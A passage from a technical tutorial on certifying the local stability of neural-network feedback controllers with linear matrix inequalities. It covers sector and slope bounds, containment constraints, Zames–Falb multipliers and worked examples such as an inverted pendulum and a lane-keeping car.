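With the global sector, $\alpha = 0$, so the top-left entry is $0.21$ for every $\lambda$ and no multiplier works, which is the matrix form of the dead-neuron failure.

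Other multipliers work too, and the range of feasible ones narrows as the interval grows:

| $r$ | $\alpha$ | feasible $\lambda$ for $P = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.22 to 19.8 |
| 2 | 0.482 | 0.28 to 3.33 |
| 3 | 0.332 | 0.35 to 1.62 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.42 to 1.05 |
| 4.9 | 0.204 | 0.55 to 0.71 |

Computing the determinant shows that a feasible $\lambda$ exists exactly when $\alpha > 0.2$. The earlier gain calculation gave the same threshold, so in this loop the matrix inequality is no more conservative than checking every gain in the sector.

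So far $P = 1$, which describes the region $|x| \le 1$ rather than $|x| \le 4$. Multiplying $P$ and $\lambda$ by the same positive number doesn't affect whether the decrease LMI holds, and the containment LMI determines how far one can go. Here it is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 16 & 1 \\ 1 & P \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0,$$

which requires $P \ge 1/16$. Taking $P = 1/16$ and $\lambda = 0.7/16 \approx 0.044$ certifies the whole interval $|x| \le 4$.

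The same scaling works with any number of states. If the decrease LMI has a solution, a large enough multiple of it gives an ellipsoid small enough to fit inside the intervals. Containment therefore limits the size of the certified region but does not affect whether one exists.

### Three neurons with biases

The three-neuron network on the plant $x^+ = 1.2x + u$ tests the offset sectors and the second layer. For $|x| \le 1$, the first two neurons have the sector $[0.202, 0.762]$. The third has the interval $[-0.964, 0.964]$ and therefore the sector $[0.773, 1]$. With $P = 1$ and multipliers $\lambda = (1.5, 1.5, 3)$, the decrease LMI in the variables $(\Delta x, \Delta w_1, \Delta w_2, \Delta w_3)$ is

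$$\begin{bmatrix} -0.484 & 1.446 & 1.446 & -1.2 \\ 1.446 & -7.638 & -4.638 & 5.319 \\ 1.446 & -4.638 & -7.638 & 5.319 \\ -1.2 & 5.319 & 5.319 & -5 \end{bmatrix} \prec 0.$$

The matrix's largest eigenvalue is about $-0.12$, so the inequality holds. The first-layer weights and half-widths are all 1, so containment requires $P \ge 1$, and $P = 1$ meets this with equality. The certificate therefore covers every initial state with $|x| \le 1$.

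The third neuron's input is $\Delta w_1 + \Delta w_2$, so its sector adds the matrix entry $-4.638$ that couples the first two neurons. The biases affect the matrix only through the sector bounds.

### Why the argument is not circular

The proof proceeds one time step at a time to avoid circularity. The sectors are valid only while the state stays in the region, and it stays there because $V$ decreases, which the proof derives from the sectors. Suppose that the state $x(k)$ lies in $\mathcal{E}$ at step $k$.

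1. The containment LMIs put every first-layer pre-activation in its interval at step $k$. They compare two fixed sets, the ellipsoid and the region defined by the intervals, and say nothing about how the state moves.
2. Interval propagation puts every later pre-activation in its interval at the same step, so all the sector inequalities hold at step $k$.
3. The decrease LMI then gives $V(x(k+1)) \le V(x(k)) - \epsilon\|x(k) - x_*\|^2$ for some fixed $\epsilon > 0$.
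4. Since $V(x(k)) \le 1$, the next value is at most 1 as well, so $x(k+1)$ lies in $\mathcal{E}$.

The proof that $x(k+1)$ lies in the ellipsoid $\mathcal{E}$ uses only the sectors at step $k$, so it does not depend on any bound on the pre-activations at step $k+1$. By induction, a trajectory that starts in $\mathcal{E}$ stays there. Because $V$ is nonnegative, its decreases along the trajectory sum to at most 1, so $\|x(k) - x_*\|$ converges to zero.

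A two-state loop shows what goes wrong without containment. Add a second state $y$ that decays by itself and pushes the first:

$$z^+ = 1.1z - 0.5\tanh(z) + y, \qquad y^+ = 0.5y.$$

The neuron's only input is $z$, so its interval $|z| \le 4$ restricts the state to a strip that is unbounded in $y$. The function $V = z^2 + 30y^2$ satisfies the decrease LMI, again with $\lambda = 0.7$. From $z = 0$, $y = 10$, where the neuron's input is at the center of its interval, $V$ falls from 3000 to 850 in one step. But $z$ is now 10, where the sector no longer holds, so the LMI no longer guarantees a decrease. $V$ falls twice more, to 428 and 410, and then rises as $z$ grows without bound.

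The containment LMI excludes this start. It allows the level set $z^2 + 30y^2 \le 16$, in which $|y|$ never exceeds about 0.73.

With other kinds of Lyapunov function, a decrease on a region may prove nothing at all. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, work with polynomial candidates for $V$ and give the example $x^+ = 2x$, which is plainly unstable. On $|x| \le 1/2$, the non-negative function

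$$V(x) = \tfrac15 (x-2)^2(x+2)^2$$

decreases at every step from any nonzero state, because it has a local maximum at the origin and the state moves away from it. No level set $V \le \gamma$ contains the origin and also fits inside $|x| \le 1/2$. Earlier methods of this type therefore solve a second optimisation problem, which looks for the largest level set inside the region. In Theorem 1 the positive definite $P$ puts the minimum of $V$ at the equilibrium, and the containment LMIs make the level set fit, so one optimisation does both jobs.

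### Choosing the region size

The theorem takes the half-widths as given, and choosing them involves a trade-off. A large $\delta$ gives loose sectors, so the decrease LMI may have no solution, or only ones with a long, thin ellipsoid. Reducing $\delta$ tightens the sectors but confines the ellipsoid to a smaller region. $P$ and $\lambda$ enter the inequalities linearly, but $\delta$ also determines the sector slopes, so the solver can't optimise over all three together. Yin and colleagues suggest using the same $\delta$ for every first-layer neuron, solving the problem for each $\delta$ on a grid up to the largest feasible value, and keeping the best result.

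In the one-state loops the ellipsoid always fills the whole interval, so the best $\delta$ is simply the largest feasible one. The two-state loop shows the trade-off. If $P$ is restricted to diagonal matrices, the calculation can be done by hand. Let $a = 1.1 - 0.5\tanh(\delta)/\delta$ be the largest factor that the sector allows for $z$. Then $V = z^2 + cy^2$ decreases for every gain in the sector when

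$$c > \frac{4}{3(1 - a^2)}.$$

The ellipse reaches $\delta$ in the $z$ direction and $\delta/\sqrt{c}$ in the $y$ direction. The table gives the limiting values:

| $\delta$ | reach in $y$ | area | trace of $P$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.9 | 3.76 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 5.6 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 8.7 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 9.7 | 1.76 |
| 4.5 | 0.58 | 8.2 | 3.04 |
| 4.9 | 0.27 | 4.2 | 13.7 |

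The ellipse's area peaks at about 9.8 near $\delta = 3.8$, although values of $\delta$ up to about 4.9995 are feasible. At the largest feasible $\delta$, the ellipse has almost no width in $y$.

What counts as best also depends on how one measures size. Yin and colleagues minimise the trace of $P$, which is the sum of $1/a_j^2$ over the half-axes $a_j$ of the ellipsoid. This objective is linear, so the problem stays convex, but lengthening the shortest axis reduces the trace most. In the example, minimising the trace gives $\delta \approx 2.9$ instead of 3.8. The trace also depends on units, because measuring an angle in degrees instead of radians changes which axis counts as short. A change of units multiplies every volume by the same factor, so it does not affect comparisons by volume. One can therefore minimise the trace at each grid point and then compare the results by volume, which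 is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det P}$.

A coarse grid of $\delta$ values can miss the best region, but every certificate it yields is still valid because each solution is a complete proof for its own $\delta$. All the ellipsoids are worth keeping, not only the largest, because each can cover states that the others miss. The ellipse for $\delta = 4$ reaches farther in $z$ and the one for $\delta = 3$ reaches farther in $y$, and the loop converges from every state in either.

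After a successful solve, one can tighten the intervals. Over the ellipsoid, the input to neuron $i$ varies by at most $\sqrt{W_i^1P^{-1}W_i^{1\top}}$, which for many neurons is less than $\delta$. One can shrink each interval to this range, recompute the sectors in all layers and solve again. The old ellipsoid remains feasible, possibly with different multipliers, so the optimum cannot get worse.

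### Checking the solver's answer

Semidefinite solvers work in floating-point arithmetic and stop when the constraints hold to within a tolerance, so the returned $P$ and $\lambda$ may violate them slightly. Yin and colleagues leave a margin by requiring the decrease matrix to be at most $-10^{-6}I$. It is still worth rebuilding the matrices from the returned numbers and checking them separately from the solver:

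1. Set any slightly negative multiplier to zero, then compute the largest eigenvalue of the decrease matrix. It should be negative by clearly more than the rounding error.
2. Check that the smallest eigenvalue of $P$ is positive.
3. Compute the ratio $W_i^1P^{-1}W_i^{1\top}/\delta_i^2$ for each first-layer neuron, and multiply $P$ and $\lambda$ by the largest ratio. If that ratio is above 1, the ellipsoid shrinks until it fits. If it is below 1, the ellipsoid grows until it touches an interval's boundary.

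Simulations from the edge of the ellipsoid are a useful test of the code. $V$ must fall at every step of every run, so any rise points to a mistake, such as a missing bias or an interval computed for the wrong layer. A thousand runs without a rise add nothing to the proof, but they are evidence that the code has no such mistakes.

### The inverted pendulum

Yin and colleagues tried the method on a pendulum of mass 0.15 kg and length 0.5 m, balanced upright by a motor. They trained the controller by policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the weights directly to improve the reward. The network has two layers of 32 tanh neurons and no biases.

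With $\delta = 0.1$ for all first-layer neurons, they used a second theorem from the same paper, which adds constraints on other uncertain or nonlinear parts of the loop, such as the sector for the gravity term, to the decrease LMI. That sector holds only for angles up to 0.73 rad, so the ellipsoid must also stay within that range. This limit has the same form as the interval on a neuron, so a containment LMI with the row $[1 \;\; 0]$ and half-width 0.73 can enforce it.

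The motor's torque limit acts as one more activation function, a saturation with local sector $[u_{\max}/\bar{u},\, 1]$, where $u_{\max}$ is 0.7 Nm. One more step of interval propagation gives $\bar{u}$, the largest command the network can produce while the first-layer pre-activations stay in their intervals. If $\bar{u}$ is below 0.7 Nm, the motor never saturates in the region and the analysis can omit the clipping. Like the neurons' sectors, this sector loosens as $\delta$ grows, because a larger region allows larger commands.

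The one-state plant shows how the two lower slopes combine. Suppose the controller commands $-\tanh(x)$ on the plant $x^+ = 1.1x + u$ and the motor clips it at 0.5. On $|x| \le r$, the neuron's lower slope is $\tanh(r)/r$. Once $\tanh(r)$ exceeds 0.5, the clipping function's lower slope is $0.5/\tanh(r)$. Their product, $0.5/r$, must stay above 0.1 for the state to shrink, so the sector condition holds for any $r$ below 5. That is also the loop's true limit, because tanh and the clipping function both have their lowest gain at the edge of the interval.

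For the nonlinear pendulum with torque clipping, Yin and colleagues found an ellipsoid that lies inside both the strip $|\theta| \le 0.73$ and the region where the first-layer intervals hold. They plot it with simulated trajectories but do not report its area. The result assumes that sampling every 0.02 s describes the motion accurately. Their other example, a car, used a larger region size of 0.6.

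### Newer loops with the same certificate

More recent work has kept the containment LMI but changed the feedback loop being certified. Ma and colleagues treat controllers that do not receive the state at every step. In their event-triggered scheme, the sensor sends a new measurement only when the state has changed enough since the last one. In their self-triggered scheme, the controller computes in advance when it will need the next measurement. The decrease condition becomes much larger because it has to cover the steps between measurements, when the network acts on an old state.

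They tested both schemes on an inverted pendulum controlled by a neural network with 32 + 32 tanh neurons, trained to imitate model predictive control. Over 800 time steps, the event-triggered sensor sent 739 measurements when it checked its rule at every step and 179 when it checked every fourth step. The self-triggered scheme needed between 218 and 222, depending on the starting state. They obtained ellipsoidal regions for both schemes, and the event-triggered scheme's region shrank as the checks became less frequent.

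The largest of the three region sizes (0.25, 0.35 and 0.45) gave the largest ellipsoid in both schemes. The best event-triggered result is not certified, however, because it used an upper slope of 0.97 for the first-layer neurons. The chord slope of tanh approaches 1 near zero, so that sector excludes values that the neurons take. The best self-triggered result used 1.03, which is valid but looser than necessary. A looser sector cannot enlarge the best possible region, so the solver probably did not reach the optimum for the slope of 1. One possible reason is that the objective, $\log\det P_1$, where $P_1$ is the block of $P$ for the plant's state, is concave. Minimising it is therefore not a convex problem, although Ma and colleagues call it one.

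In 2026, Zhang, Coulson and Xu showed in *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* how to certify the loop without knowing $A$ and $B$. They record a short run of states and inputs and write the decrease LMI in terms of these data. For a plant with $n$ states and $m$ inputs, $n + m$ steps are enough if the recorded state-input pairs are linearly independent. Without noise, the data then determine $A$ and $B$ exactly, so the new LMI is equivalent to the old one and has the same size. If the data are noisy, many plants could have produced them, and a single larger LMI certifies the loop for all of these plants.

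The example in Zhang and colleagues uses the pendulum controller of Yin and colleagues on a linearised pendulum, with three recorded steps. The certified region has an area of 1.76 without noise and 1.42 with it, about 20% less. The noise was very small; its total size over the three steps was at most about 0.0007. The areas don't apply to the original experiment, because the linear model leaves out the $\sin\theta$ term and Zhang and colleagues use a friction coefficient of 0.05 Nms/rad, where the original paper lists 0.5.

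## Adding slope bounds

A sector limits a neuron's gain at each time step but does not link one step to the next. On $[-2, 2]$ a tanh neuron lies in the sector $[0.482, 1]$, so if its input is 1 at one step and 1.01 at the next, the sector allows its output to jump from 0.482 to 1.01. The real output rises by about 0.004. A slope bound applies to any two points on the graph, so it also limits how much the output can change between steps. With a slope of at most 1, the output in this example can rise by no more than 0.01.

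### Local slope formulas

Because a chord's slope is an average of derivatives, the tightest slope bound on an interval $[l, u]$ runs from the smallest derivative on that interval to the largest. For tanh this gives

$$m = \min\big(1 - \tanh^2(l),\; 1 - \tanh^2(u)\big), \qquad L = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } l \le 0 \le u, \\ \max\big(1 - \tanh^2(l),\; 1 - \tanh^2(u)\big) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

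Yin and colleagues use the same $m$ but set $L = 1$ on every interval. The tighter $L$ matters only for neurons whose biases keep their inputs on one side of zero. On $[1, 3]$, for example, the slope bound is $[0.0098, 0.420]$.

The lower slope $m$ is much smaller than the sector's $\alpha$. For a neuron that rests at zero on $[-r, r]$:

| $r$ | slope bound, $m = 1 - \tanh^2(r)$ | sector, $\alpha = \tanh(r)/r$ |
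| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.420 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.482 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.200 |

For large $r$, $\alpha$ falls like $1/r$, while $m$ falls exponentially, like $4e^{-2r}$. The slope bound falls faster because it must hold even for two neighbouring points at the flat end of the curve, whereas the sector bound averages the derivative from the centre.

The slope bounds on a given interval do not depend on the resting point $v_*$. For tanh on $[0, 2]$, the slope bound is about $[0.070, 1]$, while the sector around $v_* = 1$ is $[0.202, 0.762]$.

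Slope bounds for tanh convert to slope bounds for the sigmoid in the same way as sector bounds do. The sigmoid's derivative lies between 0 and 1/4 for every input, so the sigmoid is slope-restricted globally, although *Graph Neural Network-Based Distributed Optimal Control for Linear Networked Systems* (2025) describes it as slope-restricted only locally.

*Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities* (Pauli, Gramlich and colleagues, 2021) gives slope bounds for ReLU neurons. The bound is $[1, 1]$ if the neuron is always active, $[0, 0]$ if it is always inactive and $[0, 1]$ if it can switch. Moving the resting point away from the kink narrows the sector, but the slope bound of a neuron that can switch stays at $[0, 1]$.

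SiLU and GELU need a search over the interval, because their derivatives can reach a minimum or maximum in its interior. If $|\varphi''| \le M$ and the grid spacing is $h$, subtracting $Mh/2$ from the smallest sampled derivative and adding $Mh/2$ to the largest gives valid slope bounds.

Slope bounds also apply to nonlinearities outside the network. In the pendulum example, Yin and colleagues give the gravity remainder $\theta - \sin\theta$ a slope bound of $[0, 0.2548]$ in addition to its sector, which is about a third as wide.

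### What slopes prove on their own

If one of the two points is always the resting point, a slope bound turns into the sector $[m, L]$, which is looser than the local sector. Replacing the sector with a slope bound therefore shrinks the certified region. In the loop

$$x^+ = 1.1x - 0.5\tanh(x),$$

the lower slope must exceed 0.2. The condition $1 - \tanh^2(r) > 0.2$ holds for $r$ up to about 1.44, whereas the sector certifies nearly everything up to 4.9995.

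The slope certificate proves something stronger, though. Take two trajectories $x$ and $y$ that both start in the region. The difference of their tanh values is $s(x - y)$ with $s$ between $m$ and 1, so

$$x^+ - y^+ = (1.1 - 0.5s)(x - y),$$

and the gap between them shrinks at every step. This is false farther out. Starts at 3 and 3.1 move to about 2.802 and 2.912, so the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.11, although both trajectories converge to zero in the end. The limit of 1.44 is therefore exact for the property that $|x - y|$ always shrinks.

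Control engineers call a constraint on pairs of points "incremental". *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) defines a local version in which each point in the pair has its own set of allowed values, and uses it to design controllers.

Incremental bounds are useful when the equilibrium moves. Adding a constant push of 0.281 to the loop above moves the equilibrium from 0 to about $x = 1$. A sector certificate then needs a new sector around the new equilibrium. The slope certificate still applies without recalculation and proves convergence from any start within about 0.44 of the new equilibrium. *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers* (2020) uses the slope restriction in this way, as a quadratic constraint around each neuron's steady-state input.

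To certify convergence to a single known equilibrium, one should keep the sector and add the slope information to it.

### The off-by-one constraint

The simplest way to add slope bounds is to apply the slope inequality to each neuron's values at steps $t-1$ and $t$. A stronger constraint, which Lessard, Recht and Packard call the off-by-one constraint, sums terms over the whole trajectory. They used it in *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2014) to bound how fast optimisation algorithms such as gradient descent converge. Yin and colleagues then applied it to neural network controllers.

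For one neuron with slope bound $[m, L]$, define

$$p_t = \Delta w_t - m\,\Delta v_t, \qquad q_t = L\,\Delta v_t - \Delta w_t.$$

These are the neuron's vertical distances from the lower and upper lines through its resting point. Both are zero at rest, and neither ever decreases as $v$ increases, because every chord has a slope between $m$ and $L$. The sector inequality for $[m, L]$ is simply $p_t q_t \ge 0$. The off-by-one constraint is

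$$\sum_{t=0}^{k} p_t\,(q_t - q_{t-1}) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } k, \qquad q_{-1} = 0.$$

A plot of $p$ against $q$ shows why it holds. Since the two rise together, the possible points lie on a rising curve through the origin. Let $S_t$ be the area between this curve and the $q$-axis from 0 to $q_t$, which is never negative.

Now let the neuron move from $q_{t-1}$ to $q_t$. If it moves right, the curve is highest at the end of the move, so the area grows by at most the rectangle $p_t(q_t - q_{t-1})$. If it moves left, the curve is lowest at the end, and the area shrinks by at least the size of the corresponding rectangle. In both cases

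$$p_t(q_t - q_{t-1}) \ge S_t - S_{t-1}.$$

Adding these inequalities cancels all the intermediate areas, and the sum is at least $S_k$, which is nonnegative. Lessard and colleagues prove the result for gradients of convex functions in any dimension. In one dimension, this area is the quantity that telescopes in their proof.

Individual terms in the sum can be negative. With $m = 0$ and $L = 1$, a tanh input that goes from 2 to 1 gives the terms $0.999$ and $-0.607$. Their sum, 0.391, is positive as required.

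The constraint rules out a neuron whose gain changes while its input stays the same. Suppose the input is 1 at two successive steps, and the output is 0 at the first and 1 at the second. Both points lie in the sector $[0, 1]$, but the sum is $0 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot (0 - 1) = -1$, which violates the constraint, so no function with slopes in $[0, 1]$ can produce these outputs.

### What changes in the certificate

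The constraint needs the value of $q$ from the previous step, so the analysis has to store it as an extra state:

$$\psi_{t+1} = -q_t = \Delta w_t - L\,\Delta v_t, \qquad \psi_0 = 0.$$

This adds one state per neuron to the analysis but doesn't change the controller. For a plant with four states and 64 neurons, the Lyapunov matrix $P$ grows from $4 \times 4$ to $68 \times 68$, which raises its number of distinct entries from 10 to 2,346. The solver also finds a second non-negative weight for each neuron's off-by-one constraint.

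Control engineers call a constraint on such a sum an integral quadratic constraint. It is "hard" if the sum is non-negative up to every finite time, and "soft" if only the infinite sum has to be non-negative. A local certificate with an ordinary quadratic $V$ relies on the hard version. The induction is the same as with sectors alone, except that the proof sums the decrease inequalities from step 0 to step $k$, which gives $V(k+1) \le V(0) \le 1$. With a soft constraint, the sum could be negative at step $k$ and become non-negative only later, when the state might already have left the region.

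Lessard and colleagues point out that such a $V$ is not strictly a Lyapunov function, because it can rise at some steps. Simulation tests of the code should therefore check that $V$ never exceeds its starting value, rather than that it falls at every step, as with the sector-only certificate.

Slope bounds also change what the certified region means. Because $\psi$ starts at zero, the region for an equilibrium at the origin is the slice $x^\top P_x x \le 1$, where $P_x$ is the plant's block of $P$. At later steps $\psi$ is usually nonzero, so a trajectory may leave the slice temporarily before it converges. The plant's state does stay in the projection of the full ellipsoid onto the plant's states, which is larger than the slice.

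### Zames–Falb multipliers

The off-by-one constraint compares the present only with the previous step. In the 1960s O'Shea, Zames and Falb developed a whole family of such comparisons. For one neuron, the members that look only at the past are

$$\sum_{t=0}^{k} p_t\Big(q_t - \sum_{\tau \ge 1} h_\tau\, q_{t-\tau}\Big) \ge 0, \qquad h_\tau \ge 0, \quad \sum_\tau h_\tau \le 1.$$

With all $h_\tau = 0$ this is the sector $[m, L]$, and with $h_1 = 1$ it is the off-by-one constraint. The filter $M(z) = 1 - \sum_\tau h_\tau z^{-\tau}$, where $z^{-1}$ means a delay of one step, is called a Zames–Falb multiplier. (This is a different use of the word from the weights $\lambda_i$.)

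Multipliers may also be acausal, meaning that they use future values. The simplest example swaps the roles of $p$ and $q$, giving $\sum q_t(p_t - p_{t-1}) \ge 0$. Unlike the off-by-one constraint, it excludes a neuron that is fully on at one step and off at the next with the same input. A proof that moves forward in time can still use acausal constraints by adding each product to the sum once both of its values are known. Pauli and colleagues prove that the constraints are hard when arranged this way, so they can support a local certificate.

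*Convex searches for discrete-time Zames–Falb multipliers*, by Carrasco, Heath and colleagues (2018), shows that a long enough multiplier with finitely many delays can replace any multiplier with infinite memory. The products of $h_\tau$ and the constraint's weight enter the LMI linearly, so the solver can choose the values of $h_\tau$.

A small loop shows what one delay can add. Let the measurement reach the controller one step late:

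$$x_{k+1} = 0.9\,x_k - g\tanh(x_{k-1}).$$

For every constant gain in $[0, 1]$ in place of tanh, the loop is stable if $g < 1$. For $g > 1$ the origin is unstable. With the global bounds $[0, 1]$, a certificate exists if, for every frequency $\omega$,

$$\mathrm{Re}\left[\big(1 - h e^{-i\omega}\big)\left(1 + \frac{g}{e^{i\omega}(e^{i\omega} - 0.9)}\right)\right] > 0.$$

Setting $h = 0$ gives the circle criterion, which uses the sector alone and works only up to $g \approx 0.836$. Now take $h = 0.45$, which mixes 55% of the sector constraint with 45% of the off-by-one constraint. Multiplying by the positive number $|e^{i\omega} - 0.9|^2$ and writing $c = \cos\omega$ turns the left-hand side into

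$$(1 - g)(1.81 - 1.8c)(1 - 0.45c) + 1.8\,g\,(c - 0.45)^2\left(\tfrac{10}{9} - c\right).$$

The first term is positive for $0 < g < 1$ and the second is never negative, so the certificate holds for every such $g$ and from every initial state. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* that a multiplier that depends only on past values makes the LMI's $P$ positive semidefinite, so only the frequency test needs to be checked.

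For $g = 0.95$, a local sector can also succeed, but only if its lower slope is above 0.448, which limits the magnitude of the neuron's input to about 2.18. The off-by-one constraint removes this limit, even though it uses the global slope bound $[0, 1]$.

Zames–Falb multipliers do not extract everything from a slope bound. Carrasco had conjectured that they do for a single nonlinearity, meaning that whenever the test fails, some function within the slope bound destabilises the loop. Kharitenko (2026), in *Existence of stable Lur'e systems for which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb stability test fails*, disproved this in July 2026. The counterexample is the linear system

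$$G(z) = \frac{1.1z + 0.6}{z^2 + 1.8z + 0.9}$$

in a loop with one nonlinearity whose slopes lie between 0 and $\kappa$. No Zames–Falb multiplier works beyond $\kappa \approx 1.8408$, and the loop is known to be unstable for some nonlinearity once $\kappa$ reaches 2.1471. Kharitenko's test instead uses general quadratic inequalities that hold for any $N$ successive input-output pairs of an increasing function. The largest certified $\kappa$ was:

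| $N$ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zames–Falb | 0.2845 | 0.8035 | 1.7046 | 1.7336 | 1.8315 |
| general inequalities | 0.3317 | 1.2304 | 2.0784 | 2.1466 | 2.1466 |

The new test closes nearly the whole gap. Kharitenko also gives a certificate in exact fractions for $N = 4$ and $\kappa = 2$ to exclude rounding errors. A two-step counterexample from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro helped motivate the work.

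The test needs a separate matrix condition for each of the $(N+1)!$ ways to order the $N$ values and zero, which is 5,040 conditions for a single nonlinearity when $N = 6$. It is therefore not yet practical for a network, but it does mean that a failed search over Zames–Falb multipliers is not evidence that the loop is unstable.

### The vehicle experiment

Yin and colleagues measured the effect of slope information in their car example. The plant's four states are the distance to the lane edge, the heading error, and their rates of change. A network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons, trained by policy gradient, sets the front-wheel angle every 0.02 s. The analysis assumes a straight road.

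The certificate also covers two imperfections in the steering. The angle saturates at $\pi/6$ radians, and an unknown linear system with gain at most 0.1 adds an error to the saturated command. Both add quadratic constraints to the LMI.

With $\delta = 0.6$ for every first-layer neuron, Yin and colleagues ran the analysis twice, first with local sectors alone and then with the off-by-one constraint added:

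| constraints on the neurons | trace of $P_x$ | $\det(P_x^{-1})$ | largest feasible $\delta$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| local sectors | 4.4 | $3.2 \times 10^5$ | 0.67 |
| local sectors and off-by-one | 2.9 | $1.1 \times 10^6$ | 1.4 |

The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to $\sqrt{\det(P_x^{-1})}$, although they describe it as proportional to $\det(P_x^{-1})$. The determinant grew by a factor of about 3.4, so the volume grew by a factor of about 1.9. In four dimensions, the axes are therefore about 17% longer on average.

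The increase in the largest feasible $\delta$, from 0.67 to 1.4, is more striking. At $\delta = 0.67$ the first-layer neurons have the sector $[0.873, 1]$. At $\delta = 1.4$ the lower slope of that sector drops to 0.632, and the later layers' sectors are looser too. Sectors this loose cannot certify the loop alone, but they can when combined with slope bounds, which limit how the neurons' gains change between steps.

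A comparison at $\delta = 0.6$ may not be fair to either method, since each has its own best region size. Pauli and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same controller and searched for the $\delta$ that gives the lowest trace:

| constraints on the neurons | lowest trace | largest feasible $\delta$ | unknowns | time per solve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sectors | 3.842 | 0.67 | 98 | 0.88 s |
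| sectors and causal Zames–Falb, one delay | 2.726 | 1.47 | 2,754 | 124 s |
| sectors and acausal Zames–Falb, one delay | 2.696 | 1.51 | 9,442 | 2,095 s |

The causal version is equivalent to the off-by-one constraint. It still reduces the trace by 29% when both methods use their best $\delta$, so the improvement does not come from a favorable choice of region size. However, each solve takes about 140 times as long. Also looking one step ahead reduces the trace by only another 1% and multiplies the solve time by a further 17, which does not seem worthwhile for this loop.

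How much slope bounds help also depends on the feedback loop. Pauli and colleagues tested a linearised pendulum whose controller had two layers of five tanh neurons and was trained to imitate model predictive control. Zames–Falb constraints on separate neurons barely improved on sector bounds. The certified region grew noticeably only when the constraints also linked different neurons.

It therefore makes sense to solve with sectors first and add the off-by-one constraint only if the region is too small. A certificate remains valid if only some neurons have this constraint, so the extra states can go to the neurons with the widest sectors, where the constraint can help most. Adding it to ten neurons in the car example would give $P$ 105 distinct entries instead of 2,346, before counting any states for the steering uncertainty.

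### Later dynamic constraints

Requiring each sum to be non-negative by itself at every finite time is one source of conservatism. *Robust Exponential Stability and Invariance Guarantees with General Dynamic O'Shea-Zames-Falb Multipliers* (Scherer, 2023) relaxes this requirement by adding a terminal cost, which is a quadratic function of the filter's state, to the sum. Only the total then has to be non-negative. $V$ must stay non-negative after subtracting the same cost, so $V$ and the cost together still keep the state bounded. Scherer demonstrates the method on linear systems with saturation. Kharitenko suggests the same change for the more general inequalities but notes that the known construction relies on the special structure of Zames–Falb multipliers.

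Only some of the work on neural networks uses dynamic constraints. *Graph Neural Network-Based Distributed Optimal Control for Linear Networked Systems* combines local sectors and slope bounds with integral quadratic constraints to analyse recurrent controllers spread over a network of plants. Vahedi Noori and colleagues derive a larger family of constraints for ReLU alone, which contains all the Zames–Falb constraints for slopes in $[0, 1]$, and *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026) applies dynamic constraints to recurrent ReLU networks. The extra states are harder to handle when the certificate is part of training, because the matrices change with the weights. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) uses constraints on single time steps and leaves integral quadratic constraints to future work.

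## Using more than one sector per neuron

Tight intervals alone leave most of the two-layer loop

$$x^+ = 1.1x - 0.5\tanh(3w_1 - 2w_2), \qquad w_1 = w_2 = \tanh(x),$$

uncertified. With exact intervals, separate sectors reach a radius of about 1.04 out of a true 3.81. Constraints that link neurons can recover much of this loss. Extra constraints on a single neuron can help too, but mostly with computing ranges.

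### Linking neurons that share an activation function

Two neurons with the same activation function give two points on the same graph. If the function's slopes lie between 0 and 1, the chord between these points does too, so

$$(w_i - w_j)\big((v_i - v_j) - (w_i - w_j)\big) \ge 0.$$

In other words, the difference between the outputs lies between zero and the difference between the inputs. This is the slope inequality from the previous section, applied to two neurons at one time step instead of one neuron at two time steps. This version needs no extra states in the analysis.

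In the two-layer loop $v_1 = v_2 = x$, so the inequality becomes $-(w_1 - w_2)^2 \ge 0$ and forces $w_1 = w_2$. The second-layer input $3w_1 - 2w_2$ is then simply $w_1$. The first layer's lowest gain rises from $3\tanh(r)/r - 2$ to $\tanh(r)/r$ for a region of radius $r$, and the remaining loss comes from the interval of the second-layer neuron:

| intervals | radius limit, separate sectors | radius limit, with the link |
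| --- | --- | --- |
| interval bound propagation | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| linear bounds | 1.01 | 2.1 |
| polytope with one difference | 1.02 | 2.4 |
| exact | 1.04 | 3.81 |

In this loop, exact intervals and the link together reach the true limit, but neither does alone. Exact intervals without the link reach only 1.04, and the link with propagated intervals reaches only 1.00. The limits in the last column come from the lowest gain that the constraints allow. For propagated and exact intervals, the decrease LMI also has a solution at every smaller radius if the link's multiplier is large enough.

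The link can also tighten the intervals. Including it in the problem that bounds $3w_1 - 2w_2$ makes the bound exact, because $3w_1 - 2w_2$ equals $w_1$ when $w_1 = w_2$. Fazlyab and colleagues include such couplings in their semidefinite bounds on a network's output, and allow them between neurons in different layers that share an activation function. They describe the gain as largest for deep networks.

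The neurons need not be duplicates. Suppose the second one receives $0.9x$ instead of $x$. Its output then differs from the first neuron's by at most $0.1|x|$, and the output difference never has the opposite sign to the input difference. With exact intervals, the link raises the limit from about 1.23 to about 3.80, while the true limit is still about 3.81. For two neurons whose inputs are only weakly related, the same inequality allows a wide range of output differences and helps less.

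If both neurons stay in an interval on which the slopes lie between $m$ and $L$, the link can use these local numbers:

$$\big((w_i - w_j) - m(v_i - v_j)\big)\big(L(v_i - v_j) - (w_i - w_j)\big) \ge 0.$$

The interval must contain both neurons' intervals, because the chord can connect any point in one to any point in the other.

A network with 64 neurons has 2,016 pairs. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, give every pair a non-negative weight and add the ordinary sector constraints. The sum has the compact form

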